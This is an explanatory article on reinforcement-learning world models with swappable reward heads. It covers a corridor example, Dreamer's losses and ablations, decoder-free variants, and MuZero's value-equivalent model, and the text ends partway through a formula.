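# Task-agnostic world models with swappable reward heads in reinforcement learning

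## What are a world model, a reward head and a reward swap?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Game-playing programs and many robot controllers learn this way. Most of them learn a single task, and if the reward changes to define a new one, the program usually needs more trial and error in its environment before it does the new task well.

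Some other agents learn a world model, which predicts what happens next given the current situation and an action, and use a separate predictor attached to it, the reward head, to predict reward. In principle, an engineer can then do a reward swap, which means replacing the reward head and keeping the rest of what the agent has learned. Whether this works depends a good deal on how the world model was trained. In quite a few systems where the reward head looks detachable, the reward has also shaped the world model.

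### Basic terms

At each time step the agent observes something of its environment and picks an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward. The state is information about the present that is enough to predict what comes next. A chess position is a state, but a single camera frame usually isn't, because it doesn't show speeds or anything behind a door. An agent that works from images therefore has to estimate the state from past observations and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

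The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy.

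Value combines the effects of the environment's dynamics, the agent's behavior and the reward function. If the reward function changes, every value the agent has stored may be wrong, even though the dynamics are the same. This is the basic reason for storing knowledge of the environment separately from values.

### Learning with and without a model

An end-to-end model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly from reward. Standard algorithms such as DQN, PPO and SAC work this way, running a network once on the observation to choose an action. The agent doesn't need to represent where the action leads. A model-based agent also learns to predict the consequences of its actions, and uses those predictions to decide what to do.

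Most current world models predict latent states rather than raw images. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, a compact internal code, and the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The reward head predicts the reward from the latent state. The term "world model" sometimes includes the reward head and sometimes doesn't. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes the reward in its formal definition, but a few pages later it describes a world model as approximating the environment's transitions "and optionally" its rewards. This inconsistency only causes problems when someone wants to change the reward. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes more firmly between the world model, which is descriptive, and the planner that uses it, which is normative. It says that conflating them makes it hard to tell a wrong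 prediction from a wrong objective.

Agents use a world model either to train before acting or to plan each action. In imagination training (the older name is background planning), the agent practises on trajectories the model generates. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the future reward they will bring. In the real environment, the actor then chooses actions directly, without searching. In decision-time planning, the agent searches through the model's predictions before each action and takes the first step of the best plan it finds.

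An actor trained in imagination has weights fitted to the old reward, so swapping the reward means training a new actor. A planner works out its actions afresh at every step, so it can in principle switch to the new reward immediately. But many planners search only a few steps ahead and rely on a learned value estimate for everything beyond that, and this estimate was learned for the old reward.

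Relying on a model's predictions introduces a problem that researchers call model bias. Prediction errors accumulate over a long imagined trajectory, and a policy trained in a faulty model tends to exploit the model's errors.

### One corridor, two rewards

For example, suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a red room beyond cell 1 and a blue room beyond cell 4. The agent starts in cell 3, and the episode ends when it enters either room. Task A gives a reward of 1 for entering either room. Task B gives a reward of 1 for entering the red room and −1 for entering the blue room. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

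The world model here is a short table: left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, right from cell 4 leads to the blue room, and so on. It contains no rewards. Reward head A outputs 1 for each room and 0 for every cell. Reward head B outputs 1 for the red room, minus 1 for the blue room and 0 for every cell.

From cell 3, blue is two moves away and red is three. Under task A the return for going to blue is 0.9, and for going to red 0.9², or 0.81, so the agent should turn right. Under task B the same walk to blue returns minus 0.9, while red still returns 0.81, so it should turn left. The same calculation for every cell gives:

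| Cell | Value, task A | Best move, task A | Value, task B | Best move, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left | 1 | left |
| 2 | 0.9 | left | 0.9 | left |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.81 | left |
| 4 | 1 | right | 0.73 | left |

The same table of transitions gives the "best move" column for both tasks. A model-free agent trained on task A would have kept only that task's column. In task B, it would walk into the blue room, lose 1, and have to relearn from such losses, because it has no record of where "right" leads.

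### Three procedures that go by the name of a swap

Researchers use several quite different procedures to give an agent a new reward, and the differences affect what a good result is evidence for.

The most thorough of them is to relabel and retrain. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the second half of Plan2Explore, an agent that explores before it has any task. When a task arrives as a reward function, the procedure applies that function to the stored experience to label each step with a reward, and fits a reward head to those labels. It then trains a new actor and critic on trajectories that the existing world model generates. The transfer is called zero-shot if the agent collects no further experience, and few-shot if it adds a few episodes of the new task. In the corridor, relabelling means changing every "entered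 blue, received 1" in the log to "entered blue, received minus 1", and then training the policy again. The agent doesn't have to move through the corridor again, but someone has to supply a reward function that can score old experience.

With a decision-time planner, an engineer can instead change only the scoring function. From cell 3, a planner that looks three moves ahead has eight sequences to consider. Those that begin right, right end in the blue room, left three times ends in the red room, and the rest reach neither. The planner goes right if it scores the sequences with head A and left if it uses head B, with no training in between. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) gives this as the main attraction of planning for an agent that meets one task after another, because the same dynamics serve different reward functions "without adaptation".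 The planner must still search deep enough. If it looked only two moves ahead, it would find the low score for blue under task B but would never find red. The scorer can also be separate from the world model. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a robot planner, the world model supplies the dynamics and a vision-language model can judge from the final state whether the robot succeeded.

Engineers can also train one network on several tasks at once, with a label or description of the current task as an input, and later change that input. A corridor agent trained on both A and B would switch from going right to going left as soon as the label changed. No part of the network is replaced, and it has already seen rewards for both tasks, although the result looks like a reward swap from outside. A third task that rewarded only staying in the corridor would test whether the network can handle a reward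 it wasn't trained on, and there is no general guarantee that it would succeed.

*World Action Planner* argues theoretically that the second of these procedures can handle more tasks than a task-conditioned policy. It constructs a family of tasks in which the reward has a simple form but the best action switches back and forth many times as the task varies. A planner only has to learn the dynamics and the simple reward, because it searches for the best action once it is given the task. A policy has to represent every switch itself, which is impossible if its score is a low-degree polynomial. Because the tasks were designed for this argument, they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

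### When is a model task-agnostic?

The corridor example worked for two reasons. The model had separate entries for red and blue, although task A gives no reason to tell them apart. It also covered both ends of the corridor, although an agent pursuing task A from cell 3 would soon have settled on turning right and stopped visiting the left end. A model is "task-agnostic" if it is not shaped by any particular reward. It can fail to be task-agnostic in either respect, so it helps to examine the training loss, the training data and the architecture separately.

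The loss, which is the error the model is trained to reduce, depends on the task if it includes an error in predicting reward. A model trained to predict the next cell must distinguish the rooms, but a model trained only to predict task A's rewards doesn't have to. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, is a well-known system close to the reward-only end of this range.

A world model's training data is task-agnostic if the agent gathered it without pursuing a reward. Sekar and colleagues had Dreamer, a model-based agent, collect data only while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tried to use its model for running backward and for flipping in both directions. Dreamer's model did about as badly as one trained on random movement, while the model from Plan2Explore's task-free exploration handled all of these tasks. Data collected while learning to run forward plainly contains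 little about flipping, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data perfectly, since Dreamer's reward predictor also helps to train its model.

The architecture test checks whether reward information can reach the part of the network that predicts what happens next. It overlaps with the loss test, but the two can give different results. Training sends an error signal back through the network and adjusts weights along the way. If the signal from the reward head reaches the latent state, the model learns to keep whatever the reward depends on. If an engineer cuts that path, the total loss still contains a reward term, but that term doesn't affect the dynamics. Reward information can also reach the dynamics when the loss has no reward term. For example, a model of a video game trained only on images will learn to predict the score if the score is on the screen.

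A swap can still work despite a failed test. For example, a corridor model trained on both next cells and task A's rewards would still work perfectly well for task B. The tests help show where to look when a swap goes wrong.

### From Dyna to PlaNet

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a predictive internal model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings. In reinforcement learning, the usual starting point is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. A Dyna agent applies the same learning rule to real experience and to hypothetical experience from its model. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested it on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal.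 With 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without hypothetical steps, it learned only the last step of the route from its first trip.

Dyna's model predicted the next state and the reward together, and it learned from data collected by an agent pursuing the goal. Sutton tested how Dyna handled change by blocking one path through the maze and opening another, but he did not move the reward.

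Jürgen Schmidhuber was working along similar lines with neural networks. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, he gave the agent special "pain and pleasure" inputs and trained one network to predict them along with all its other inputs, so reward was part of both the loss and the architecture. In the sequential version, the model learned from random interactions, and Schmidhuber froze its weights before the controller started to learn. In the parallel version, both learned together, which he considered an advantage because the model would concentrate on the situations the controller typically met. That is an advantage for a single task, but it creates the cheetah's problem for an agent that will later get a different reward. A year later, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed improving on random data by rewarding the controller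 for finding situations where the world model's reliability improves. In a small artificial world of 100 states, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) has the cleanest separation between world model and reward in this line of work, and its model passes all three tests. Its car-racing agent had a vision network of about 4.3 million parameters that compressed each frame, a memory network of about 420,000 that predicted the next compressed frame, and a controller of 867. The vision and memory networks learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving, and only the controller received the reward. The agent scored 906 on average, above the 900 at which the task counts as solved. Without access to the memory network, it scored 632.

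In Ha and Schmidhuber's second experiment, the world model was less independent of the task. The agent had to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and they trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions. This required the model to also predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. Because the reward was survival time, predicting death was enough to determine it. The experiment also clearly showed model bias. With the model's randomness at its lowest setting, the controller scored 2,086 in the model's simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random. With more randomness, it scored 1,092 in the real game, well above the 750 needed to solve the task.

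Data from random actions was enough because both games were easy to explore. For harder environments, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent collects new data with its current controller and the model also predicts reward. A model trained this way fails both the data test and the loss test. The clean separation between world model and task was therefore partly due to the simplicity of the games.

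*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent with no actor and no critic. At each step, PlaNet samples many action sequences, predicts the latent states each would lead to, and adds up the rewards that the reward head predicts for those states. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones around them, and after several rounds takes the first action of the resulting sequence. On simulated control tasks, it needed on average about 1/200 as much interaction with the environment as A3C, a model-free agent, and its final performance was substantially better.

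PlaNet's training ties its learned dynamics to the task, although its design is in principle ideal for changing the scoring function and Hafner and colleagues note that learned dynamics "can be independent of any specific task". The reward error and image error jointly train the latent state, and after a few random episodes all the data comes from planning for the current task. Dreamer later kept the same kind of model but replaced PlaNet's search with an actor and critic trained on trajectories predicted by the model.

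## How does Dreamer keep its dynamics apart from its reward?

Dreamer keeps its dynamics and its reward in separate networks, but the two influence each other during training. The dynamics network, which predicts what happens next, never takes the reward as an input, and the reward head is a single small, replaceable layer. However, errors in predicting reward also adjust the latent state that the dynamics network uses. When researchers blocked this effect, performance changed surprisingly little. The current reward also influences the training data, because the agent gathers experience by pursuing it, and this influence is harder to remove.

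*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, which most recent variants build on.

### Six parts of a world model

DreamerV3's latent state consists of a memory, h, which a recurrent network carries forward from step to step, and a code, z, for what the current observation adds to that memory. In DreamerV2, z was 32 variables that each took one of 32 values, whereas the original Dreamer used continuous numbers. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) found that the discrete code did better than a continuous one on 42 of 55 Atari games and worse on 8.

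At each time step, the sequence model computes the new memory from the old memory, the old code and the last action. The dynamics predictor predicts the new code from the new memory alone. The encoder then computes the actual code from the new memory and the new observation. Three more networks take the new memory and the actual code as inputs and predict the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues.

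| Part | What it computes | Does reward enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | h, from the previous h, z and action | Not as an input |
| Dynamics predictor | A guess at z, from h | Not as an input |
| Encoder | z, from h and the observation | Only if the observation reveals it |
| Decoder | The observation, from h and z | Only if the observation reveals it |
| Reward head | The reward, from h and z | Yes |
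| Continuation head | Whether the episode continues, from h and z | Only if the task determines when episodes end |

In Minecraft, the observation reveals the reward much as an on-screen score would. In an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave the agent a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. The observation included a record of which items the agent had already obtained in that episode.

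The original Minecraft environment also ended the episode when the agent broke diamond ore, so a continuation head would have learned to predict success at the task. Hafner and colleagues removed this rule because it often ended episodes before the agent could pick up the diamond.

### Three losses

Training adjusts all six parts together to reduce a total loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} \right)$$

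The prediction loss has a term for each of the decoder, the reward head and the continuation head:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

Here x is the observation, r is the reward, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. A term is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened. The middle term is the error in predicting reward. Its gradient passes back through h and z into the encoder and the sequence model, so the reward helps shape both. But a 64 by 64 color image contains 12,288 numbers and the reward is a single number, so the decoder usually provides much more feedback.

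The other two losses bring the encoder and the dynamics predictor into agreement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \text{KL}\left[\text{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\right]\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \text{KL}\left[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \text{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\right]\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p is the dynamics predictor's. The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes a value forward but blocks the error signal from going back, so each loss trains only one of the distributions. The dynamics loss moves p toward q. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, makes the code easier to predict. Once the distributions are close enough, both losses stay at 1 and training concentrates on the prediction loss.

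Reward doesn't appear in either formula, but it still affects the dynamics predictor indirectly, because the reward error helps shape the code that the predictor learns to predict.

The dynamics and representation losses could not train a useful model on their own. If the encoder gave every observation the same code, the dynamics predictor would always be right, but the codes would contain no information about the observations. The decoder prevents this collapse because it can't rebuild different images from a constant code. A variant without a decoder needs another way to prevent collapse.

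DreamerV3 also lets reward influence the latent state in a way that DreamerV2 did not. DreamerV2 held the world model fixed while the actor and critic learned. DreamerV3 trains its critic partly on stored real trajectories, to improve its estimates where rewards are hard to predict. According to PyTorch's documentation page *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the loss from this extra training can also train the latent state. When it does, the latent state adapts to long-run as well as immediate reward, so DreamerV3 separates dynamics from reward less cleanly than DreamerV2 did.

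### Practising in imagination

To learn behavior, Dreamer starts from latent states that it computed from stored experience. The actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code, since there is no real observation to encode. The reward and continuation heads predict from the resulting state. This repeats for about 15 steps. Imagining experience takes little compute because the agent doesn't need to generate images. DreamerV2 learned to play each Atari game from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

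The critic learns to predict a quantity called the λ-return, which combines the predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \left( (1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1} \right)$$

Here s is the latent state, v is the critic's estimate of its value, and λ is 0.95. At the end of the imagined trajectory, the return is the critic's estimate, which accounts for any later rewards.

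For example, suppose the corridor agent imagines walking right twice from cell 3 into the blue room, and a half-trained critic gives cell 4 a value of 0.5. Under reward head A, the second move earns 1 and ends the episode. With the corridor's discount factor of 0.9, the estimated return for the first move is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1), or 0.88, compared with a true return of 0.9. Under reward head B, the second move earns −1, so the estimate is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 1), or −0.83, compared with a true return of −0.9.

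The old critic causes only a small error here because the imagined walk reaches the room. If it stopped before reaching either room, the whole return would come from the old critic, so swapping the reward in Dreamer requires retraining the critic as well as the actor.

The actor learns by reducing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_t \left( \text{sg}\left( \frac{R^\lambda_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)} \right) \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \text{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)] \right)$$

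The policy π gives the probability of each action. If an action led to a higher return than the critic expected, training makes that action more likely. The entropy term, H, encourages the actor to keep trying different actions, and η sets its weight. S is a running estimate of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns. Dividing by S when this range is large keeps large rewards from outweighing the entropy term. This helps when swapping rewards, because the new reward may be on a very different scale. The reward head also predicts over exponentially spaced values, so the same design can handle both small and large rewards.

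This stage doesn't change the world model directly, but it soon affects it through the data. Dreamer runs the actor in the real environment, stores the experience, and trains the world model on samples from that store. As the actor improves, more of the stored experience comes from situations that the task leads to. In Minecraft, for example, the reward covers only 12 items, while the game has more than 350 crafting recipes. The trained world model is probably much better at predicting the results of mining iron than those of most other things a player could do.

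### Blocking the reward's error signal

Hafner and colleagues tested how much DreamerV2's latent state depends on reward prediction. They trained a separate agent for each of 55 Atari games and put a stop-gradient between the latent state and the reward head. The reward head still learned to predict reward, so the actor could train on imagined trajectories, but the head's errors no longer affected the latent state. In another version, they blocked the gradients from the images instead.

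| | Games better | Games worse | Games tied (within 5%) | Median score (human gamer = 1) | Mean score (world record = 1, capped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | – | – | – | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Reward signal blocked | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Image signal blocked | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The agent learned almost nothing useful without the image signal, but blocking the reward signal made much less difference. Of the 37 games where performance changed, it got worse in 22 and better in 15. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

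Blocking the reward signal did sharply lower one measure, the mean score relative to a human gamer, from 11.33 to 6.18. But Hafner and colleagues advise against relying on this measure, because a few games where the human gamer played badly have a huge effect on it. Removing a normalization layer lowered it by a similar amount while hardly affecting the other averages.

Hafner and colleagues repeated the test with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, this time blocking the error signals from both reward and value prediction, and again found that performance depends mainly on reconstruction. They suggested that future versions could pretrain on data without rewards. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap later trained Dreamer 4 to obtain Minecraft diamonds using only offline data (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

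These experiments are good evidence that Dreamer's learning signal is mostly task-agnostic. They don't rule out training a good world model from reward, since other agents use reward and value much more effectively than a Dreamer with its image signal blocked. Because some games improved without the reward signal, the DreamerV2 paper suggests that a latent state not trained on past rewards "may generalize better to new situations". That's plausible, but the experiments don't test a reward swap, since each agent had the same reward throughout.

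They also do not show that the data are task-agnostic. When the reward signal to the latent state was blocked, reward still trained the actor, and the actor still determined what the agent experienced. So blocking every reward error would not give the corridor agent any more data about the left end.

The score on the original task is also a poor test for this problem, because it hardly depends on places the agent has learned not to visit. Testing for it requires changing how the agent explores, as Plan2Explore does, or giving the agent a reward that leads it somewhere new.

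### What reconstruction wastes

Reconstruction makes the world model less dependent on reward, but it also makes the model learn a lot of detail that the current task may not need. A large background contributes many more pixels to the loss than a small ball. DreamerV2 matched or beat the model-free agents on most Atari games, but not on Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspected that the ball contributed too little to the reconstruction loss for the model to learn to represent it.

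*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) tested a more extreme case by replacing the backgrounds of 20 simulated control tasks with unrelated videos of cars driving. DreamerV3 scores 739.6 with the normal backgrounds. With the videos, the paper's reimplementation of DreamerV3 averaged 83.6, compared with 47.9 for random actions. Images decoded from its latent state reproduced details of the videos but left out the body the agent was supposed to control.

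This is a strong argument against reconstruction for an agent with one permanent task. It's weaker for an agent that will get new rewards, because whether a detail is relevant depends on the reward. For example, room color in the corridor is irrelevant only until the agent is given task B.

However, reconstruction also biases how the model prepares for future rewards. It favors large things over small ones, and future rewards may well depend on the small ones. Ideally the model would keep whatever a likely future reward might depend on, but size in pixels is only a crude guide to that.

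### Replacing the decoder

Several Dreamer variants train the latent state without reconstructing images. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) divides such decoder-free world models into a task-oriented family, which learns from rewards and values, and a representation-oriented family, which learns by matching or predicting internal codes. This distinction matters a lot for reward swaps.

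MuDreamer is task-oriented. It trains the latent state to predict reward, value, whether the episode continues, and which action led from one observation to the next. With the car videos in the background, it scored 517.0, about six times DreamerV3's score. With normal backgrounds, it scored 784.7, slightly better than DreamerV3. That score fell to 628.8 without value prediction, 648.0 without action prediction, and 505.4 without either.

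MuDreamer's latent state therefore depends more on the current reward than DreamerV3's does. Action prediction doesn't use reward, but it may not preserve all the information needed to predict a new reward. In the corridor, a model could predict the last action and task A's values perfectly without distinguishing the red room from the blue one.

The three variants from 2026 are representation-oriented. In R2-Dreamer, an encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes the latent state match it. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, use a loss based on C, a matrix of correlations between the numbers in the embedding and those in a linear projection of the latent state:

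$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The loss pushes corresponding numbers toward a correlation of 1 and all other pairs toward 0, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A constant code wouldn't correlate with anything, so the loss also prevents collapse. Training for a million steps on one control task took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 hours for a version of DreamerV3 in the same codebase.

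R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It did much better on five tasks in which Morihira and colleagues had shrunk the important objects, including a ball shrunk to a twelfth of its size. They have not yet tested it with moving, irrelevant backgrounds like MuDreamer's car videos.

Bredis and colleagues' agent, NE-Dreamer, uses a similar loss but predicts the next image's embedding instead of matching the current image's. A small transformer, a network that processes sequences, makes the prediction from past latent states and actions. On four navigation tasks that require memory, NE-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer models of the same size. When Bredis and colleagues kept the transformer but trained it to match the current embedding, nearly all of this gain disappeared. On standard control tasks, NE-Dreamer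 performed about as well as DreamerV3.

Dreamer-CDP (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) also predicts the next embedding. It scored 16.2% on Crafter, a lightweight version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to discovering new achievements. DreamerV3 scored 14.5% and MuDreamer scored 7.3%. The difference between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 was not statistically significant, and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 compared with 11.7).

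All four variants still learn partly from reward. R2-Dreamer, NE-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP replace reconstruction with a signal that doesn't use reward, but reward prediction errors still shape their latent states. R2-Dreamer also keeps DreamerV3's value loss. MuDreamer goes further and makes value prediction one of its main learning signals.

Hauri and Zenke measured how much the reward errors matter in Dreamer-CDP. Blocking them reduced its Crafter score from 16.2% to 12.7%, while removing the embedding prediction, which doesn't use reward, reduced it to 3.2%. The embedding prediction therefore contributes more than the reward errors, but the reward errors seem to help more than they did in DreamerV2's Atari games. The same test on DreamerV3 in Crafter would be needed to tell whether this is due to Dreamer-CDP's lack of a decoder or to the different kind of environment.

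All four variants also collect their data while pursuing the current task. To make one of these world models task-agnostic, an engineer would have to block the reward and value errors and change how the agent explores.

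## Why is MuZero's model tied to the reward it was trained on?

MuZero's model learns to predict only the reward, the value of a situation, and the action a search would pick there, and the last two depend on the reward. It has no decoder, and nothing else in its training makes it keep information irrelevant to the current reward. If a new reward depends on information the model has dropped, a new reward head can't recover it.

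This was a deliberate choice, and it worked extremely well for a fixed reward. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi by searching through future positions using the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules with a learned model and matched AlphaZero's superhuman play. MuZero also set a record on 57 Atari games, beating R2D2, the strongest model-free agent of the time, on 42 of them.

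### Three functions and a search

MuZero's model consists of a representation function h, a dynamics function g and a prediction function f:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function turns past observations into a latent state, s⁰, where the superscript k counts imagined steps. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function outputs a policy p and a value v for any latent state. Because the dynamics function outputs the reward, MuZero separates reward from dynamics less than Dreamer does, even in its formal design.

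To choose an action, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures starting from s⁰. Each simulation moves down the tree by repeatedly taking the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + C\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average return that earlier simulations found after this action, N is the number of times they tried it, and C sets the weight of the second term. That term steers the search toward actions the policy favors and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function predicts the reward and the next latent state, and v estimates the return from that state onward. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picked actions according to how often the search had visited them.

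Replacing only the reward output would therefore leave the value v estimating returns under the old reward, and the policy p steering the search toward actions that were good under it. In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so a search in the middle of a game relies almost entirely on v.

### A loss made of task quantities

During training, MuZero takes a stored trajectory, encodes its starting point, and runs the model forward for K = 5 steps using the actions it actually took. It then compares the predictions with what happened:

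$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(V_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) \right]$$

Here u is the observed reward. The value target V is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest. The policy target π is the share of search visits each action received. The loss also includes a small penalty on large weights.

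All three targets depend on the reward, directly or through the search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transition model has no target of its own. No loss term specifies what the next latent state should be. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw this as freedom for the agent to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

If every reward were zero, a model that used the same latent state for every observation would predict reward and value perfectly, but Dreamer's decoder would still have to learn what the environment looks like.

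MuZero's training data also depends on the task, because the agent collects it by using search to maximize the current reward. So MuZero's loss, data and architecture are all tied to the task.

The stored observations still contain whatever the latent state has dropped, so an engineer could relabel them with a new reward and train MuZero again. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, already reruns the search on old trajectories to produce fresh targets. Retraining on stored data would reduce interaction with the environment, but it would not reuse the learned model.

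### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal account of models like MuZero's. It uses the Bellman operator, which computes what a state is worth if the agent acts once under policy π and then receives v(s′) for the state it reaches:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \right]$$

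A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own operator, written with a tilde. Let Π be a set of policies and 𝒱 a set of functions that assign a number to each state. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The argument for training a model to be value equivalent is that networks have limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model that best predicts state transitions may not be value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model of the same size exists.

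Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the requirement. A properly value-equivalent model only has to give each policy in Π its correct value:

$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

If a model gives every deterministic policy the right value, the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment. The model's predictions of what happens can still be quite wrong. In a gridworld of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a model that gave every policy the right value even though it let the agent move diagonally, which the environment doesn't allow. The model's errors balanced out for the reward it was fitted to, but there is no reason to expect them to balance out for a different reward.

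### Merging the red and blue rooms

In the corridor, both rooms give a reward of 1 under task A and end the episode. A model trained on task A can therefore use one latent state for both. Every policy has the same value in this merged model as in the real corridor, so the model is properly value equivalent for all policies, and an agent planning with it does task A perfectly.

Now suppose an engineer freezes the model and fits a reward head for task B. The training data has a reward of 1 for each visit to red and −1 for each visit to blue, but the model maps both to the same latent state. A head that minimizes squared error will predict the average reward for that state. If the data contains equal numbers of visits to red and blue, the average is 0, so every route has a predicted reward of 0 and the agent can't choose between them.

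Unequal data skews the head's prediction toward the reward for the more visited room. If three quarters of the visits were to red, the head would predict 0.5 for "room". From cell 3 the agent would head for the nearest room, which is blue, and lose 1. If three quarters were to blue, the head would predict −0.5 and the agent would avoid both rooms. A larger head or longer training wouldn't help, because the color isn't in the head's input.

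MuZero's own reward output differs slightly because it takes both the latent state before the move and the action as input. "Left from cell 1" and "right from cell 4" are different inputs, and the model has to keep those cells apart to predict the policy. A new reward output could therefore learn task B even if the model merges the rooms. The problem returns if the reward comes one step later, for example if the agent has to open a box inside the room. Opening either box gives a reward of 1 under task A, so the model can still merge the rooms, and the predicted reward under task B is again an average over the two boxes.

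MuZero's loss permits this merging but doesn't require it, and a network may keep the color by accident, so how much a trained MuZero drops has to be measured. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a decoder to draw images from MuZero's latent states, with a stop-gradient so that the decoder couldn't affect them. In Chaser, a maze game, the latent state for the current frame retained the character's exact position, but the latent state predicted five steps ahead did not. A MuZero with an added reconstruction loss kept track of the position. The standard model was losing information that was useful even for the task it was trained on.

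### When the permitted models shrink

Value equivalence also has a more encouraging side for reward swaps. Adding policies to Π or functions to 𝒱 can only rule models out. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model remains, or none at all if the network can't represent it. For an environment with a finite set of states S and actions A, and a known reward, Grimm and colleagues also bounded how much freedom remains:

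$$\dim \leq |S| \left( |S||A| - mk \right)$$

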